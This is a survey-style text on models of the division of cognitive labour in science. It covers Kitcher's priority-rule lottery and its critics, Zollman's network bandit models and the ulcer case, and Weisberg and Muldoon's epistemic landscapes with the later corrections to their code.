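The planner wants more crystallographers than there would be under Marge, because nearly half of model-building's successes would only repeat what crystallography would find anyway, while about a quarter of crystallography's successes would be redundant in the same way. As Strevens argues, the priority rule moves the field in the right direction, but the benefit is very small. Moving fully from Marge's split to the planner's would raise the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if the ceilings were 0.9 and 0.6, so that both methods often succeeded, the gain would be only 0.6 points.

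Strevens's argument does not apply to Kitcher's original example, where the two methods never both succeed and whichever succeeds is automatically first. Kitcher also divides the credit differently, giving everyone on the winning side the same chance of the prize. This already draws too many people to crystallography, and in the table the priority rule makes the crowding worse. Strevens's defence of the rule therefore depends on scientists getting credit for what they add. If they share credit equally, a system that also rewarded the runners-up would do slightly better than the priority rule.

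### Knowing where everyone else is working

Scientists competing for credit can avoid a crowded project only if they know how many others are working on it. In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations, scientists who could see only a small share of their colleagues all chose the easier project, because each acted as if the colleagues she could see were the whole field. At a range of 7 units, a scientist sees about an eighth of the surface, or about 60 of the 500 scientists, and in a field of 60 the easier project would be the right choice.

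Muldoon and Weisberg ran these simulations with Marge. They argue that the priority rule would make matters worse by attracting still more people to the already too popular project, perhaps until nobody is left on the other one. Their reasoning is plausible when one project has a higher ceiling than the other. But ignorance doesn't always lead too many people to the popular project. When they gave a field of only 50 scientists slightly different beliefs about how easy the projects were, about 17 per cent ended up on the wrong project, and the harder one had too many people.

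Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that scientists can estimate what they can't see. People mostly talk to colleagues who do similar work, so they see a biased sample, and they would need to know the total number of researchers as well as the proportions. The bias is a serious problem, but the missing total seems less serious, since the balance in the simulation tipped towards the easier project only when scientists could see less than about two fifths of the field. An estimate of the field's size that was wrong by a factor of two would have been good enough. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that everyone may know what everyone else is doing in a small, close-knit field, such as the one that was looking for the structure of DNA.

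### When researchers don't want the same prize

Kitcher's prize-seekers may use different methods, but they all want to find the same structure and would all recognise it. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, point out that this assumes a shared standard. They define a standard as agreement on which problems matter, how to solve them and what counts as a solution. Fields often have several standards, with researchers clustered around each. Researchers within a cluster still compete for prizes, but they all benefit when it grows, because a prize is worth more when more people care about the problem. Crowding can therefore attract researchers instead of driving them away.

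In De Langhe and Greiff's model, each scientist has a fixed preference between 0 and 1 for each cluster. In every period she adds a bonus to each preference, equal to the cluster's share of the field's output times a number c, and contributes to the cluster with the highest total. If c is 0, the clusters stay about the same size. If c is 1 or more, the whole field ends up in one cluster and stays there, because a cluster that produces everything earns a bonus at least as large as any preference. The cluster it ends up in depends on small differences at the start and need not be the best one. With 500 scientists, five clusters and c equal to 1, the field took 66 periods on average to end up in one cluster. When scientists became more attached to a cluster the longer they had worked in it, this took between about 390 and 520 periods.

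When c is between 0 and 1, a dominant cluster can lose its position as older scientists die and new ones replace them. In one run with c at 0.75, the largest cluster attracted more than 40 per cent of the field before it declined.

The model shows that competition for credit need not keep a field diverse, but the result depends on a strong assumption about size. Scientists in the model never find out whether a cluster's work is any good, and a cluster never runs out of worthwhile questions, whereas theories do in the model De Langhe published four years later. It is also unclear how large c is in any real field. Still, the objection limits what Kitcher's lottery can explain. A prize for finding the structure of a molecule may lead some chemists to build models, but it won't attract anyone to an approach whose supporters think the structure is the wrong thing to look for.

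### Being first without being right

Romero objects to Strevens's claim that the second discovery adds nothing. The claim is true only if the first discovery is correct. In experimental science, a second team that gets the same result gives people a reason to believe it, and one that doesn't may save them from building on a mistake.

A scientist usually establishes priority by publishing in a peer-reviewed journal. Reviewers can check whether the methods look sound, but they do not repeat the experiment. Romero cites a large project that replicated only about 39 per cent of published findings in psychology. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to replicate 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11 per cent. The papers that failed to replicate had received about as many citations as those that replicated, so scientists had received credit for discoveries they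 may not have made.

Defenders of the rule could say that researchers should check their own findings before publishing. Romero answers that checking takes time, earns no extra credit, and may not convince anyone else. His example is the psychologist Daryl Bem, who in 2011 reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants that seemed to show that people could sense future events. If Bem's methods had a hidden fault, all nine experiments could share it.

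Another reply is that rivals will do the checking. Kitcher suggested in a later book that scientists can earn a good deal of credit by proving a famous scientist wrong. Romero thinks this rarely works in practice. Under the usual statistical methods, a failure to find an effect is often inconclusive, and journals prefer new findings. Ritchie and colleagues failed to replicate Bem's results in three laboratories, and the journal that had published Bem rejected their paper because it did not accept direct replications. In the social sciences, direct replications make up less than 1 per cent of published findings.

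The objection applies more strongly in some fields than others. Romero accepts that it was reasonable to assume findings are reliable in the mathematics and physics cases Merton had in mind. Kitcher's chemists can also recognise a correct structure. But where nobody can easily tell whether a result is right, a planner would want people to repeat promising work, and the priority rule gives them almost no reason to do so.

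### Who actually gets the credit

The priority rule can guide researchers only if they expect the first discoverer to receive the credit. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that Strevens treats the scientific community as a single body that hands out prestige. In reality, individual scientists each credit whoever they associate with a discovery, and prestige builds up from those separate decisions. The community can credit the wrong person even if everyone tries to credit the first discoverer. Thomas Schelling is famous for a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, although James Sakoda published a more general version first. In 1935 Grete Hermann found the flaw in a well-known proof about quantum mechanics, but physicists came to credit John Bell, who found it again in 1964.

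Rubin and Schneider simulated this process in networks of 100 scientists. New scientists joined one at a time and tended to connect to those who already had many links, so the oldest members were usually the best connected. Two scientists then made the same discovery at the same time. The others heard about it one by one, and each credited whichever discoverer the news had come from. A discoverer credited by two thirds of the network won the prestige, and otherwise the result was a tie. Older scientists won more often because news of their work travelled faster.

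In another version, some scientists belonged to a group that had mostly been kept out of the field early on. When a member of this group and a member of the established group made the same discovery, the established scientist got the credit about 42 per cent of the time and the other scientist about 17 per cent. All the simulated scientists were unbiased and equally able, so the advantage came entirely from the established group having entered the network earlier.

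Rubin and Schneider conclude that the priority rule can push the division of labour away from the best one. The mistakes about credit are not random. If they were, one could reply for Strevens that they would not matter much, because they would lower the expected reward for every approach equally. But a poorly connected researcher has more to lose by entering a race against well-connected rivals, even if she is just as likely to finish first. She may therefore avoid a crowded approach to which she could have added a lot. This could be useful if it sends people to a neglected approach that needs them. The simulation covers only ties between two discoverers, and the effect on a whole field depends on how often such ties occur and who expects to lose them.

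### Races to find real molecules

The best evidence on how much scientists lose by coming second comes from structural biology. Scientists in this field determine the structures of proteins and other large molecules, much as Kitcher's imaginary chemists do, and deposit them in a repository called the Protein Data Bank. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the repository to identify cases in which teams had raced to solve the same structure. Because it also holds results that never led to a paper, they could follow losing teams that a study of publications would miss.

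Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports on a study of more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017. Work that came second was almost 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals and 24 per cent less likely to be among its year's most cited papers. It also received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years, so if the winning paper gets 100 citations, the losing one gets about 79, or 44 per cent of their combined total. Stein (2021), whose doctoral thesis includes the study, concludes that the races are not winner-take-all.

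The rule Strevens defends is stricter than the one structural biologists work under, at least judging by citations and journals. The looser rule may not be a bad thing. In the example with two independent methods, rewarding the runners-up made almost no difference when credit followed contribution, and improved the split slightly when everyone on a side had the same chance. But researchers choose projects according to what they expect to lose, and the Kellogg article describes their fears of being scooped as exaggerated, so they may behave as if the winner took all the credit.

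In their other study, also in the thesis, Hill and Stein ask whether competition makes the work worse. In their model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project before publishing. Working longer improves the result but increases the risk that somebody else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them most. Hill and Stein tested this using the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality. They found that the structures that had looked most promising in advance did attract more competition, and that scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

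Important proteins might also be harder to work on, which would lower the quality too. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing and being first. The pattern was weaker among them, as one would expect if competition caused at least part of it. Leo Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan used a theoretical model to study the priority rule's side effects. They concluded that competition for priority makes science less reliable but that reforms can help, according to Arizona State University's *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021).

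Hill and Stein's results support half of Kitcher's account, since scientists do seem to go where they expect the largest rewards. They also show an effect that his model leaves out. The eleven surplus crystallographers in the lottery are only less useful than they would be elsewhere, but in a real race they could also make the other 55 hurry. The races provide much less evidence for the other half of his account, that a crowd on the favoured approach drives some researchers to try a different one. Hill and Stein observed teams competing to solve the same structure, and a biologist who wants to avoid such a race can pick another protein and study it with the same method.

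## Why slower agreement can help: the Zollman effect

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is before they choose, and they can recognise a correct answer. Many researchers have neither advantage. They learn how good an approach is only by working on it, and chance can make a good approach look bad for a while. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled communities of such researchers and found that they can do better when their members see fewer of each other's results. Later writers named this the Zollman effect.

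### Learning about a treatment by using it

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. He learns about a machine only by playing it, so he has to weigh learning against winning. In the medical version, researchers choose between an established treatment and a new one. They give patients whichever they think is better, and they learn about the new treatment only from patients who receive it.

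In Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), every researcher knows how well the established treatment works. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and each researcher starts with some estimate of the probability that it is better. She uses the new treatment if that probability is above one half and the old one if it is below. According to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017), the old treatment succeeds half the time and the new one has a success rate of either 0.501 or 0.499. In each round, every researcher tries her chosen treatment 1,000 times.

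With rates this close, one experiment is weak evidence. If the new treatment is better, 1,000 trials produce 501 successes on average, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. Around 46 per cent of experiments therefore produce fewer than 500 successes and count against the better treatment. Each experiment also changes opinions very little. An undecided researcher who saw 490 successes would lower her probability that the new treatment is better from 0.50 to 0.48.

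In 2010 Zollman published a second version, in which researchers are unsure about both treatments and consider every possible success rate. A researcher's belief about a treatment is now a beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. These work like successes and failures that she has already seen. Her estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β), and after s successes in n trials it becomes

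(α + s) / (α + β + n)

If α and β are both 4, she expects the treatment to work half the time. After 8 successes in 12 trials, her estimate rises to 12/20, or 0.60. If α and β were both 50, the same trials would raise it only to 58/112, or 0.52. The larger the two numbers, the harder it is to change her mind. Zollman drew them at random between 0 and 4, so a single round of 1,000 trials outweighs a researcher's initial beliefs.

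In both versions the researchers are short-sighted. They always use the treatment they currently think is better and never try the other just to learn about it. Suppose a researcher estimates that one treatment works 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, when the true rates are 75 and 80. If she works alone, she will probably use the first treatment for ever, because her results will keep confirming her estimate of it. Zollman thinks this short-sightedness is a fair picture of how scientists choose methods, because science rewards current success and a researcher who can read about her colleagues' experiments has a reason to leave the exploring to them.

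### How bad luck ends an inquiry

Zollman illustrates the danger with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who give the new treatment a 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 chance of being better. So C and D test it, while A and B keep using the old one. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

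When the four meet and share these results, each multiplies the odds she gives the new treatment by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. D's probability falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and the others' fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. Now nobody uses the new treatment. The four can learn nothing about it from using the old one, so they will never discover their mistake.

The chance of this is 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If D had seen only her own result, her probability would still have been 0.56, and she would have run another test. That test might also have gone badly, but it would have given the community a second chance.

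Researchers can fall into this trap only because they have to use the new treatment to learn about it. If they kept getting evidence about both treatments whichever one they used, a run of bad luck would only delay them.

### Three ways to connect a community

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who introduced the model in 1998, had already found that adding connections could harm an infinitely large community. If its members stand in an endless line and see only their immediate neighbours' results, they are certain to settle on the better option, given mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. With the addition of a "royal family" whose results everybody sees, the community can settle on the worse option, because unlucky results from the family mislead everyone at once.

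Zollman simulated small communities with three kinds of network. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees the results of her two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one researcher is also linked to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. A run ended when all the researchers had returned to the old treatment or all were more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one was better. Across 10,000 runs, researchers in the cycle settled on the better treatment most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. With ten researchers, the success rate was about 97 per cent in the cycle and about 89 per cent in the complete network.

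The cycle is slower, however. With average luck, a researcher needs to see about 1,150 experiments to go from 0.5 to 0.9999. If all ten researchers are using the new treatment, she sees that many in 115 rounds on a complete network. On a cycle, she sees only three experiments a round, including her own, and needs about 380 rounds.

Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. The share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links did better. Having one very well-connected member did not seem to matter in itself, so the wheel apparently does worse than the cycle because it has more links. In four of the five most reliable networks of six, losing any one link would have split the network in two.

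He then compared the most reliable network of six researchers with the complete network. After disappointing results from the new treatment, about four times as many researchers changed treatments in the complete network. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. With fewer links, unlucky results reach fewer researchers, so someone is more likely to keep using the new treatment long enough for better results to appear.

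All these figures assume that the new treatment is better. If the old one is better, researchers in every network end up using it, and having fewer links only delays this. The cycle's advantage therefore depends on how often new ideas are improvements. If half were, the gain of eight percentage points with ten researchers would shrink to four.

Zollman presents limited communication as an alternative to the prizes in Kitcher's model. Kitcher's researchers may work on an approach they think is inferior in the hope of winning credit. Zollman's researchers always work on the approach they think is best, and they stay divided only because they started with different beliefs and have seen different evidence.

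### Stubborn researchers

In the 2010 version, Zollman ran each community for 10,000 rounds and checked whether everyone had settled on the better treatment. The cycle again did best and the complete network worst. He then made the researchers more stubborn by drawing α and β from a wider range. With values of up to 7,000, a researcher's starting belief about a treatment carries as much weight, on average, as seven of her own experiments.

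This reverses the order of the networks. In a complete network of seven stubborn researchers, a few bad results no longer persuade everybody to drop a treatment, and the researchers see so many results that they eventually agree. In a cycle, each researcher sees too few results to overcome her starting belief. Many of these communities still disagree after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counts as a failure. When the maximum is about 3,000, the three networks do almost equally well, though slightly worse than the best network at either extreme.

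So sparse links or stubborn members can each protect a community from agreeing too soon, but having both prevents agreement. Zollman concludes that communities benefit from *transient diversity*, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends in agreement. Kitcher doesn't need to require that diversity give way to agreement, because the chemists in his model all know when a method has succeeded.

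### Only when the problem is hard

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with many other settings, comparing the cycle with the complete network. They first kept six researchers and 1,000 trials a round and raised the better treatment's success rate. At 0.51 the cycle's advantage was only about 2 percentage points, and from 0.53 it was effectively zero. Misleading results are rarer when the two treatments' success rates differ more. About 25 per cent of experiments count against the better treatment at 0.51, compared with about 3 per cent at 0.53.

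The advantage of slower agreement grew when each researcher ran fewer trials per round, because small samples mislead more often. It shrank in larger groups. Rosenstock and colleagues found that 100 researchers in a complete network settled on the better treatment 99.12 per cent of the time, even when that treatment's success rate was 0.501. Researchers in a cycle always settled on it, but took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20. A large group that shares everything pools so much data each round that misleading results rarely persist. It is also more likely to include someone optimistic enough to keep testing the new treatment.

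For treatments, the effect seems to occur only where it doesn't matter, since a community that wrongly keeps the old treatment at these rates loses just one success in a thousand. But Zollman also applies the model to rival theories, where the difference in success rates represents how well experiments can tell the theories apart. Which theory is true could matter a great deal even if both predict almost the same results in every affordable experiment.

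Rosenstock and colleagues accept that transient diversity helps, because this result holds across many different models, but they reject the advice to communicate less. Zollman had written that if accuracy matters above all, we should prefer "communities made up of more isolated individuals". In their 2016 preprint, they call reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation", because a community can become just as reliable sooner by adding researchers or running larger experiments. If it can do neither, its data are scarce and it needs all of them.

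They would rather change the behaviour that causes the trap by having researchers sometimes test the option they think is worse. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman had simulated this with groups of eight. The cycle did better when researchers explored about 5 per cent of the time, but the complete network did better at 35 per cent. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner found that well-connected communities cope better with members who push a fixed view regardless of the evidence.

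A community also cannot easily know whether it faces a hard problem of Zollman's kind, because that depends on how much the options differ, which its members are still trying to find out. The published paper is more cautious than the preprint. It treats the model as a "how-potentially" story, which draws attention to something that might happen in real communities and deserves further study.

### Large groups with limited time

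The simulations with 100 researchers allowed them as many rounds as they needed. *Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) set a time limit. Its simulated researchers, in random networks of up to 96, each made one trial per round, choosing between options with success rates of 0.50 and 0.49. After 2,000 rounds, fewer links were better only in groups of eight or fewer. In groups of 12 or more, the share of researchers using the better option was highest when about 35 per cent of all possible links existed. After 10,000 rounds, it was highest with about 20 per cent of links. In a large group with very few links, good results don't have time to reach everyone.

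Two networks can also have the same average success but different patterns of outcomes. With 48 researchers, the sparsest network and one with 78 per cent of all possible links both averaged about 80 per cent of researchers on the better option after 2,000 rounds. In the sparse network, most runs ended with close to 80 per cent of researchers on the better option. In the dense one, everybody chose the better option in about three-quarters of runs, and everybody chose the worse one in the rest. A planner who fears losing an approach altogether would choose the sparse network, although its members never fully agree.

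Jonard and colleagues suggest dividing a large community into groups that have many links inside them and few between them. Each group can agree quickly, and if one settles on the wrong option, the others can correct it through the links between them.

### Did one study bury the bacterial theory of ulcers?

Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease, which causes sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, some doctors blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. Research concentrated on acid until the early 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that is the major cause of the disease. Palmer had used a stain unsuitable for detecting it. Zollman argues that Palmer's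 study was too influential, and that the bacterial theory might have won sooner if fewer people had read the study or been convinced by it.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether researchers were still pursuing the bacterial theory when Palmer published. They searched PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and analysed the 162 relevant papers they could obtain. They used a program to find words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochetes are spiral bacteria), then read each occurrence in context. Only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them as one item in a longer list. The string "acid" appeared in 145 papers. If almost nobody was working on the bacterial theory, Palmer's study can't be why researchers abandoned it.

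A broader search of the database supports this. It found 10 papers from 1943–1953 that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria, most of them unrelated to the bacterial theory, and 13 from 1954–1964. These were about 0.4 per cent of the papers on peptic ulcers in each period, so there was no visible drop after Palmer.

Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the theory's decline. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not replicate their findings. Treatments that reduced acid seemed to work, especially an operation to cut the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion. Many doctors blamed stress, an idea that gained support when ulcers became common among troops in the Second World War. By the 1940s some researchers thought that several causes acted together, so they were not facing a bandit problem with two options.

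The study covers only one database, one language and the decade before Palmer, and it may have missed papers that PubMed mislabelled. It doesn't establish when or why the theory lost most of its supporters. But those who blame Palmer now need to show evidence of his influence, since nobody had properly documented it.

Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will find a better example. It would have to show a community pursuing the superior theory and then dropping it mainly because misleading results had spread widely. Misleading results usually start a controversy instead, which keeps both theories in contention. A widely circulated study also reaches people who can find its faults. Two researchers had pointed out the problem with the stain in a 1940 paper that Palmer himself cited.

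Zollman's version of the story does not fit his own model very well either. In the model, researchers reach the wrong conclusion through bad luck, and more trials would correct the error. Palmer's sample was already large, and examining another thousand people with the same stain would have repeated his mistake, so the community needed someone to use a different method.

### Experiments with groups of people

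The evidence from experiments is mixed. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies in which people worked on a problem while seeing some or all of each other's solutions. In most of these tasks, the danger was settling on a fairly good solution and missing a better one. Misleading results, which cause the trouble in Zollman's model, played a smaller part.

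In 2008 Winter Mason and colleagues found that fully connected groups did best on problems with only one good solution. On more complex problems with several good solutions, groups did better in "small-world" networks, where people are linked mostly to their neighbours and to a few more distant members. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd reported a stronger effect in 2016. Their participants combined ingredients into remedies for a virus, and a successful remedy could become an ingredient in later ones. The best remedies required discoveries from different lines of work. No fully connected group managed to combine these discoveries, but more than half of the partially connected groups did.

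But in a large study in 2012, Mason and Duncan Watts found that fully connected groups did best even on complex problems. People in these groups kept trying different strategies although they could see everyone's solutions. In a 2015 study of a similar task, Jesse Shore and colleagues found that participants paid attention to what their neighbours were doing and avoided repeating it. The simulated researchers in Zollman's model never do this, because they take account of each other's results but not of how many people are already working on each option. Real researchers may therefore need less protection from each other's results than simulated ones.

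Smaldino and colleagues cite an older experiment that is harder to interpret. In 1955 Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon gave each member of a group of five a card with several symbols and asked the group to find the one symbol that all the cards shared. Groups with the fewest open channels of communication did best. The task had a single answer, which members could find by pooling the information on their cards, so the result probably reflects how efficiently they organised themselves and has little to do with variety of ideas.

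### How general is the benefit of delay?

Smaldino and colleagues argue, much more broadly than Zollman, that any mechanism that prolongs transient diversity will improve the solution a group ends up with. Besides sparse networks, these mechanisms include group members starting with more varied ideas, communicating less often, copying each other imperfectly, or being reluctant to abandon their own solutions. They find the same pattern in six families of models, including bandit problems and the landscape models in which researchers search a space of possible approaches.

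A group that preserves diversity of opinion doesn't always benefit from it. In a model by Jingyi Wu, a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised group, which pays attention to everybody's. The dominant group learns from less evidence, so its members keep a variety of opinions for longer, and the marginalised group learns from this longer exploration. Compared with a community where neither group ignores the other, the marginalised group is more likely to find the right answer and the dominant group is less likely to.

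Smaldino and colleagues accept that delay wastes time on problems that individuals can solve by trial and error, and that it can do more harm than good when a decision is urgent. Members also need to want the same thing and agree on which solution is better. Combining mechanisms that slow agreement doesn't always add to the benefit. Zollman's stubborn researchers on a cycle stay divided for longer than any of his other communities and do worse as a result. If this case is excluded because their diversity was not transient, the principle that transient diversity helps comes close to being true by definition. To use the principle, a community has to know in advance how much delay is enough, and in the models that amount depends on the problem.

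More recent work tends to favour a compromise between sparse and dense networks. *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) models animals searching for food and finds that the group searches best at an intermediate level of connection, where its diversity lasts for a while and then disappears. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of humans and AI systems, suggests that adding links gradually lets a group explore first and then use what it has found.

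The number of links may also be the wrong focus. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) cites evidence that a group's success depends more on whether its members know different, complementary things than on the shape of its network alone. In *Belief and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) now describes the relationship between networks and belief as quite complex, with few general lessons.

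*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026), an experiment with groups of language models, suggests that visible disagreement can be a poor measure of diversity. Temporary dissent had the predicted benefits in groups running on GPT-4o mini. In groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it helped only when the models revised their views as well as varying their answers. Both are older models, so newer ones may behave differently.

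What researchers share can matter as much as how many people they share it with. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, return to the chemists' choice between phlogiston and oxygen. Each simulated chemist considers both theories, with a set of predictions for each and a degree of support for one over the other. In one experiment, eight chemists measured how much gas a burning substance takes up, on which the simplified theories agree. Another eight measured the change in its mass, on which the theories disagree. When the chemists shared only what each theory predicted, the first group favoured phlogiston and the second favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

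More communication helped in this model, for a reason consistent with Zollman's explanation of the trap. The chemists keep receiving the same kinds of measurement whichever theory they favour, so an early preference for the wrong theory does not stop them from getting evidence against it.

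## Searching an unknown landscape of research approaches

Kitcher's chemists know both ways of finding their molecule, and Zollman's researchers know which treatments they are comparing. In much of science, nobody has a list of the possible approaches. Researchers discover what an approach is worth by trying it, usually after working on a similar one. A discovery can also give other groups more to do rather than end the work. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) gives an example from synthetic biology, where one group of chemists made new building blocks for DNA, a second built them into a strand, and a third used computers to study how stable the molecules were.

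Weisberg and Muldoon represent a research topic as an epistemic landscape. The topic is about as broad as the subject of a specialised conference, such as how young children engage in pretend play. Each point on the landscape is an approach, which combines a research question with instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Similar approaches are close together, and the height of a point is the significance of what a researcher would learn there.

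Their map is a grid of 101 by 101 patches, or 10,201 approaches. A scientist who walks off one side reappears on the opposite side. Most of the map is flat ground with no significance, but it has two smooth hills, one slightly higher than the other. The simulated scientists start at random places on the flat ground and don't know where the hills are. Visiting a patch uses no resources, and a single visit reveals everything the approach can show.

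### Controls, followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists each follow one of three rules. "Controls" ignore everyone else. They walk in a straight line while the ground rises, and step back and turn in a random direction if it falls. On flat ground they occasionally change direction. "Followers" look at the eight patches around them and move to an already visited one that is higher than their own. If there is none, they try an unvisited patch. "Mavericks" prefer unvisited patches and turn back only when the ground falls.

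Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, taking 6,075 cycles on average. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers found both in 12 per cent of runs. Ten mavericks found both in 99 per cent of runs, taking 80 cycles on average.

Weisberg and Muldoon also measured "epistemic progress", the share of patches on the hills that somebody had visited. 400 followers covered 17 per cent of the hills in 1,000 cycles, 400 controls covered 69 per cent in 10,000 cycles, and 400 mavericks covered 90 per cent in 200 cycles.

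Adding mavericks to a community of followers seemed to help more than the mavericks' own work could explain. Ten mavericks raised coverage from 7 to 15 per cent in a community with 100 followers, and from 17 to 28 per cent in one with 400. If the mavericks had done all the extra work themselves, the gain should have been no larger in the bigger community. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks also help followers by leaving trails that lead them out of places where they are stuck.

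A community of only mavericks still did best. Weisberg and Muldoon nevertheless recommended many followers and a few mavericks, because followers can borrow techniques and equipment from their neighbours and so should need fewer resources. Their model doesn't include resource use, so it could not test this argument. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, added a demand on scientists' time by making them wait ten steps whenever they entered an unvisited patch. With this delay, an even mix of mavericks and followers was on higher ground after 200 steps than mavericks alone.

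### What the program actually did

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) thought the controls' results looked suspiciously bad, and re-examined the model in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. They tried two simpler rules, again with groups of ten. Under the first, scientists walked in straight lines and ignored the hills. On a grid without edges, almost any straight path eventually crosses every patch, and these groups found both peaks in 99.8 per cent of runs, after 1,855 steps on average. Under the second, scientists wandered at random until they reached a hill and then climbed it. These groups found both peaks in 98.9 per cent of runs, after 249 steps. The controls were supposed to combine straight lines with climbing, yet they had taken more than three times as long as the straight-line walkers and 24 times as long as the random ones.

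The explanation was in the original code, which Weisberg and Muldoon had made available. Under the published rule, a control on flat ground takes a step in every cycle, but in the program it stood still 98 per cent of the time and otherwise took one step in a random direction.

The program also let followers move to a visited patch that was only as high as their own, although the published rule required it to be higher. A follower alone on flat ground would take one step and then go back to the patch she had just left, because it counted as visited. She then moved back and forth between the two patches forever, which is why followers who did not start beside a hill almost never found one.

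Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and ran the comparison again.

| Rule | Ten scientists: runs that found both peaks | Average steps when they did | 100 scientists: share of the hills covered after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mavericks | 75% | 121 | 37% |
| Followers | 79% | 123 | 23% |
| Controls | 100% | 107 | 67% |

So the claim that mavericks vastly outperform everyone else is wrong. Controls, who pay no attention to their colleagues, do better than mavericks on every measure in the table. Mavericks still cover more ground than followers, but Pöyhönen points out that this is partly because epistemic progress is measured by the patches a community has visited, and the maverick rule is designed to visit new ones. The mavericks' own results were also worse than Weisberg and Muldoon had reported, and errors in the other two rules can't explain that difference.

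The claim that mavericks stimulate followers also fails. Alexander and colleagues counted the discoveries of each group separately. Without mavericks, 100 followers covered 23 per cent of the hills. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers' share was 21 per cent, so all of the improvement came from the mavericks. If anything, the followers hindered the mavericks, since 50 mavericks covered 19 per cent of the hills alongside 100 followers but only 12 per cent alongside 400.

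Alexander and colleagues distinguish variety in the approaches researchers work on, which is what Kitcher's planner wants, from variety in how researchers choose an approach. Researchers who all choose in the same way can still end up working on different approaches. To show this, they simulated a "swarm" in which each scientist turns away from any colleague who gets too close. With 100 scientists, half of the swarms found both peaks within 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks and 41 for controls. The comparison is not quite even, because swarm scientists on a hill occasionally have a flash of insight about which way the peak lies. Still, the result shows that a community whose members all follow the same rule can spread out well if that rule keeps them apart.

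### Explorers and extractors

Even with the code corrected, Weisberg and Muldoon's followers often repeat what others have done, although a second visit to a patch is worth nothing in the model. Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, a draft of an article she later published, argues that this is a poor picture of cautious scientists, who like to do work similar to other people's but have little reason to repeat it.

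In Thoma's version, nobody revisits a patch if a new one is within reach. "Explorers" climb when alone, but when they come across other people's work, they move to the new patch farthest from it. "Extractors" move to the new patch closest to the best discovery others have made nearby. She simulated groups of 40 scientists and measured how much of the landscape's total significance they discovered. After 150 rounds, the results depended heavily on how far a scientist could see and move in one round.

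| Range of sight and movement | Extractors only | Mixed group | Explorers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring patches | 30% | 60% (half explorers) | 67% |
| Up to ten patches | 85% | 93% (40% explorers) | 58% |

At the longer range, Thoma found the division of labour one might expect, with explorers discovering the hills early and then moving on while extractors work through the surrounding patches. At the shortest range, extractors rarely reach the hills, because they avoid patches that others have visited and can't step over the explorers' trails that block their way. Thoma suspects that this is a side effect of the flat map, since a landscape with more dimensions would offer more ways around a trail.

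Mixed groups beat both kinds of uniform group at every stage once scientists could move three patches at a time. In a later version, *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2014), Thoma accordingly states that division of labour helps only if scientists are flexible enough to take up a fairly different topic and know enough about work unlike their own. She adds that the benefit grows as they become more flexible and informed.

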